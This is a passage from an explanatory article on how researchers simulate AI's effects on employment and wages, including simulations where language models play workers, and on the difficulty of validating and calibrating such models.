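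In April 2026, OpenAI published a framework that classifies occupations but does not simulate workers. Such a classification is easier to check and explain than a simulation, and a government could use it to decide which occupations to watch. But it does not show where workers go after losing their jobs, and in del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' model, that movement raises unemployment among childcare workers. OpenAI also sells the technology whose effects it is classifying, which is a reason for outsiders to make their own classification.

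### Agents played by language models

In the models so far, a programmer or economist writes the agents' rules. Some researchers now use a language model to make the decisions instead, by describing a person's age, job and circumstances in a prompt and asking the model what that person would do.

The largest example simulated 8.4 million people, about the population of New York City. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper on predicting AI's effect on labour, reports that Chopra and colleagues used it to simulate who would take part in the labour force, and compared the totals with census and labour statistics. Asking a language model about each person would be extremely expensive, so the simulation groups similar people and applies the model's answers to the whole group. It studied the COVID-19 pandemic, so its match with past statistics is weak evidence of how New Yorkers would respond to AI.

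*Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses AI directly with a much smaller simulation of 1,000 Chinese workers, each with an age, occupation, wage and level of exposure to AI. Each simulated year, a language model chooses whether an employed worker will learn new skills, change occupation, stay put or quit. Fixed rules then set the result. A worker who successfully learns new skills earns 21% more, one who tries and fails loses 5%, and one who stays put in a highly exposed job takes a 25% pay cut.

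After five simulated years, the best-paid tenth of workers earned 7.66 times as much as the worst-paid tenth, up from 5.27 times at the start. The researchers also ran the simulation 30 times with and without AI, and again with workers who chose at random. The table shows the average pay ratio after five years.

| Who decides | Without AI shocks | With AI shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.40 | 7.31 |
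| Random choice | 5.77 | 5.68 |

More than half of the rise in the pay ratio also happened without AI. When workers chose at random, AI made no clear difference. The estimated effect of AI, about 0.9, therefore comes from how the language model simulates workers' reactions to it. This effect is also smaller than the difference between language models, since the ratio after five years ranged from 8.78 to 9.82 when three other models made the decisions.

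Hu and colleagues compared only the starting population with real data. Its occupational and age shares were within five percentage points of official statistics, and its wages were within 5%. A close match was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had drawn the workers from distributions based on those statistics. They did not check the workers' decisions, which look unrealistic. In the basic scenario, the 1,000 workers tried to improve their skills 3,289 times in five years, about two-thirds of the maximum if each could try once a year. The number in highly exposed jobs fell from 180 to one. The researchers describe their results as evidence about mechanisms, not a validated forecast of Chinese wages.

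Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy*, propose simulating the employees of a particular organisation. Each agent would represent a real employee who had agreed to take part, and would draw on personnel records, psychological questionnaires and perhaps data from calendars and messaging tools. Before introducing an AI tool, managers could simulate several ways of introducing it and compare how the agents' trust, engagement and use of the tool changed day by day. The paper gives no results showing how accurate the predictions are.

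It does list the tests such a system should pass. The moods and attitudes of simulated employees should match those of real ones in their averages, variation, correlations and speed of change. The system should also reproduce the known effects of past policy changes. This last test is harder than matching averages, because a simulation could get the average level of trust right and still predict that a new AI tool raises trust when it actually lowers it.

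### The dispute over validity

Critics argue that such agents reflect what a language model has learned about people, including its biases, and not necessarily how people behave. Vaid and Whillans themselves note that language models are biased towards Western, educated and industrialised populations, which is a particular problem when simulating Chinese workers or a company with offices in many countries.

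Matching known totals does little to answer this criticism, since Rahmandad and Sterman's refitted equations also matched the totals with the wrong parameters. Language models add a further problem because their training data may include the statistics that researchers later use to test them. If so, a simulation of 2020 is not an out-of-sample test, even if the researchers themselves gave the model no data from that year.

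In their 2026 review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg found that many studies judged their agents by whether the behaviour looked believable. A language model is trained to write plausible text, so one would expect believable answers from it whether or not the simulation is accurate.

Even formal tests may check very little. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms that use a language model to decide whether to adopt AI. The program lets each firm consider only three of the four AI suppliers at a time, so a statistical test that confirmed this limit, which the theory of limited attention predicts, shows only that the program works as designed. The researchers also ran better checks, comparing the spread of AI among the firms with known patterns of technology adoption and with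 a simulation that uses ordinary rules.

Defenders reply that ordinary agent-based models also depend on their makers' assumptions. The 25% pay cut in Hu and colleagues' simulation is a fixed rule, and it may be as wrong as any of the language model's decisions. Language models can also respond to situations that nobody has written a rule for, such as a worker whose employer offers retraining in a town with few other jobs. Lee cites research in which language-model agents reproduced the general findings of classic economic experiments, and argues that simulation can explore conditions that have not yet occurred. But Lee regards it as a complement to existing methods, useful for generating and testing hypotheses. Vaid and Whillans likewise want managers to use it to choose which pilot projects to run, not as a substitute for running them.

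All four language models in the wage study predicted a wider gap, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they learned from much of the same text and worked under the same wage rules. Reproducing a classic experiment is also weak evidence if the training data described it. A better test would be to run new experiments and publish the simulation's predictions before collecting people's answers.

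Whether simulated workers help depends on the decision they inform. An organisation could use them cheaply to discard a few poor plans before a trial with real employees, which would expose most mistakes. A government that cut unemployment benefits because simulated workers found new jobs quickly would have no such safeguard.

### A technology that changes during calibration

AI tools gain new abilities while researchers are still estimating how firms respond to the old ones, so firms' past decisions may be a poor guide to AI's future effect on work. Models of household solar adoption largely avoided this problem because a solar panel in Austin did the same thing in 2012 as in 2004, at a lower price.

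Suppose a survey finds that managers stop hiring junior staff once AI can do 60% of a junior's tasks. A year later AI can do 80%, but managers have learned how often it makes mistakes and now wait until it can do 85%. An agent-based model that still uses the 60% threshold would wrongly predict that hiring stops. If managers had come to trust AI more instead, the model might predict too little change. Data on total hiring cannot show whether a change in hiring came from AI's abilities or from the managers' threshold.

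Modellers also have no completed case to calibrate on, because no country has yet gone from first adopting generative AI to a new steady level of employment. Generative AI has been in wide use only since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gives about 16 quarters of data, half as many as Souyris and colleagues used to fit their solar model. Early evidence, such as Borri and colleagues' study of job postings, covers less than a year.

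Data on older automation are an imperfect substitute for data on AI when calibrating these models. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest using changes in each occupation's employment during past recessions. That would help to estimate how easily workers move between occupations, but jobs lost to software may not return when demand recovers, as most jobs lost in a recession do.

Lee describes further obstacles. Firms adopt AI where they expect the largest gains, and sometimes because they cannot find staff, so they differ from other firms before they adopt it. A model based on data from those firms would probably overstate AI's effect on the others. Outcomes such as wages and employment take years to appear, and statisticians later revise the figures.

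Better individual records would help, as they did for the San Diego solar model, where rules learned from household data outperformed rules tuned to totals. For AI, a researcher would need to know which firms bought which tools, how their staff used them and what happened to those workers afterwards. Companies hold most of this information but seldom share it. Lee recommends partnerships between governments, firms and universities, along with competitions in which teams publish forecasts of employment by occupation and are scored as the data arrive.

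### Comparing policies and locating losses

A simulation can compare policies under the same assumptions even without a reliable forecast. In Yuan and colleagues' model, 84% of firms were using AI by the end when they could insure against losses from its mistakes, compared with 75% when they could not. On average, 1.3 of the 300 firms went bankrupt with insurance and 4.3 without it. To estimate losses from AI mistakes, the researchers had an AI agent carry out about 68,000 office tasks and recorded its failures, so the model is partly based on measured behaviour. However, the comparison covers only three pairs of runs and depends on how realistic the simulated firms' decisions are, so an insurer would want a trial before setting its prices.

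A comparison can also show why a policy disappoints. Hu and colleagues simulated a training subsidy of 3,000 yuan for workers who earn less than 80,000 yuan a year. It produced 547 more attempts to learn new skills but only 134 more successes, because many of the workers it attracted had a low chance of succeeding. The pay ratio fell a little compared with the scenario without a subsidy. The numbers should not be expected to match reality, but the result is a good reason to measure who completes subsidised courses as well as who enrols.

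Some conclusions depend less on exact forecasts. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' model, adding links between occupations that share similar tasks reduces the harm from automation. An employment agency could apply this by retraining people from occupations where long-term unemployment is rising for similar ones where it is falling. The agency would need to know which workers have few similar occupations to move into, and could check the model by asking them, but it would not need an accurate forecast of the national unemployment rate.

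Researchers could now test that ranking against Frank and colleagues' records of unemployment by occupation and state from 2010 to 2020. A modeller could build the network from job changes before 2010, feed in the actual changes in demand for each occupation, and predict where unemployment would rise. If the network ranked occupations better than exposure scores alone, agencies would have some evidence for using it to decide where to offer retraining, though the test would cover years before generative AI.
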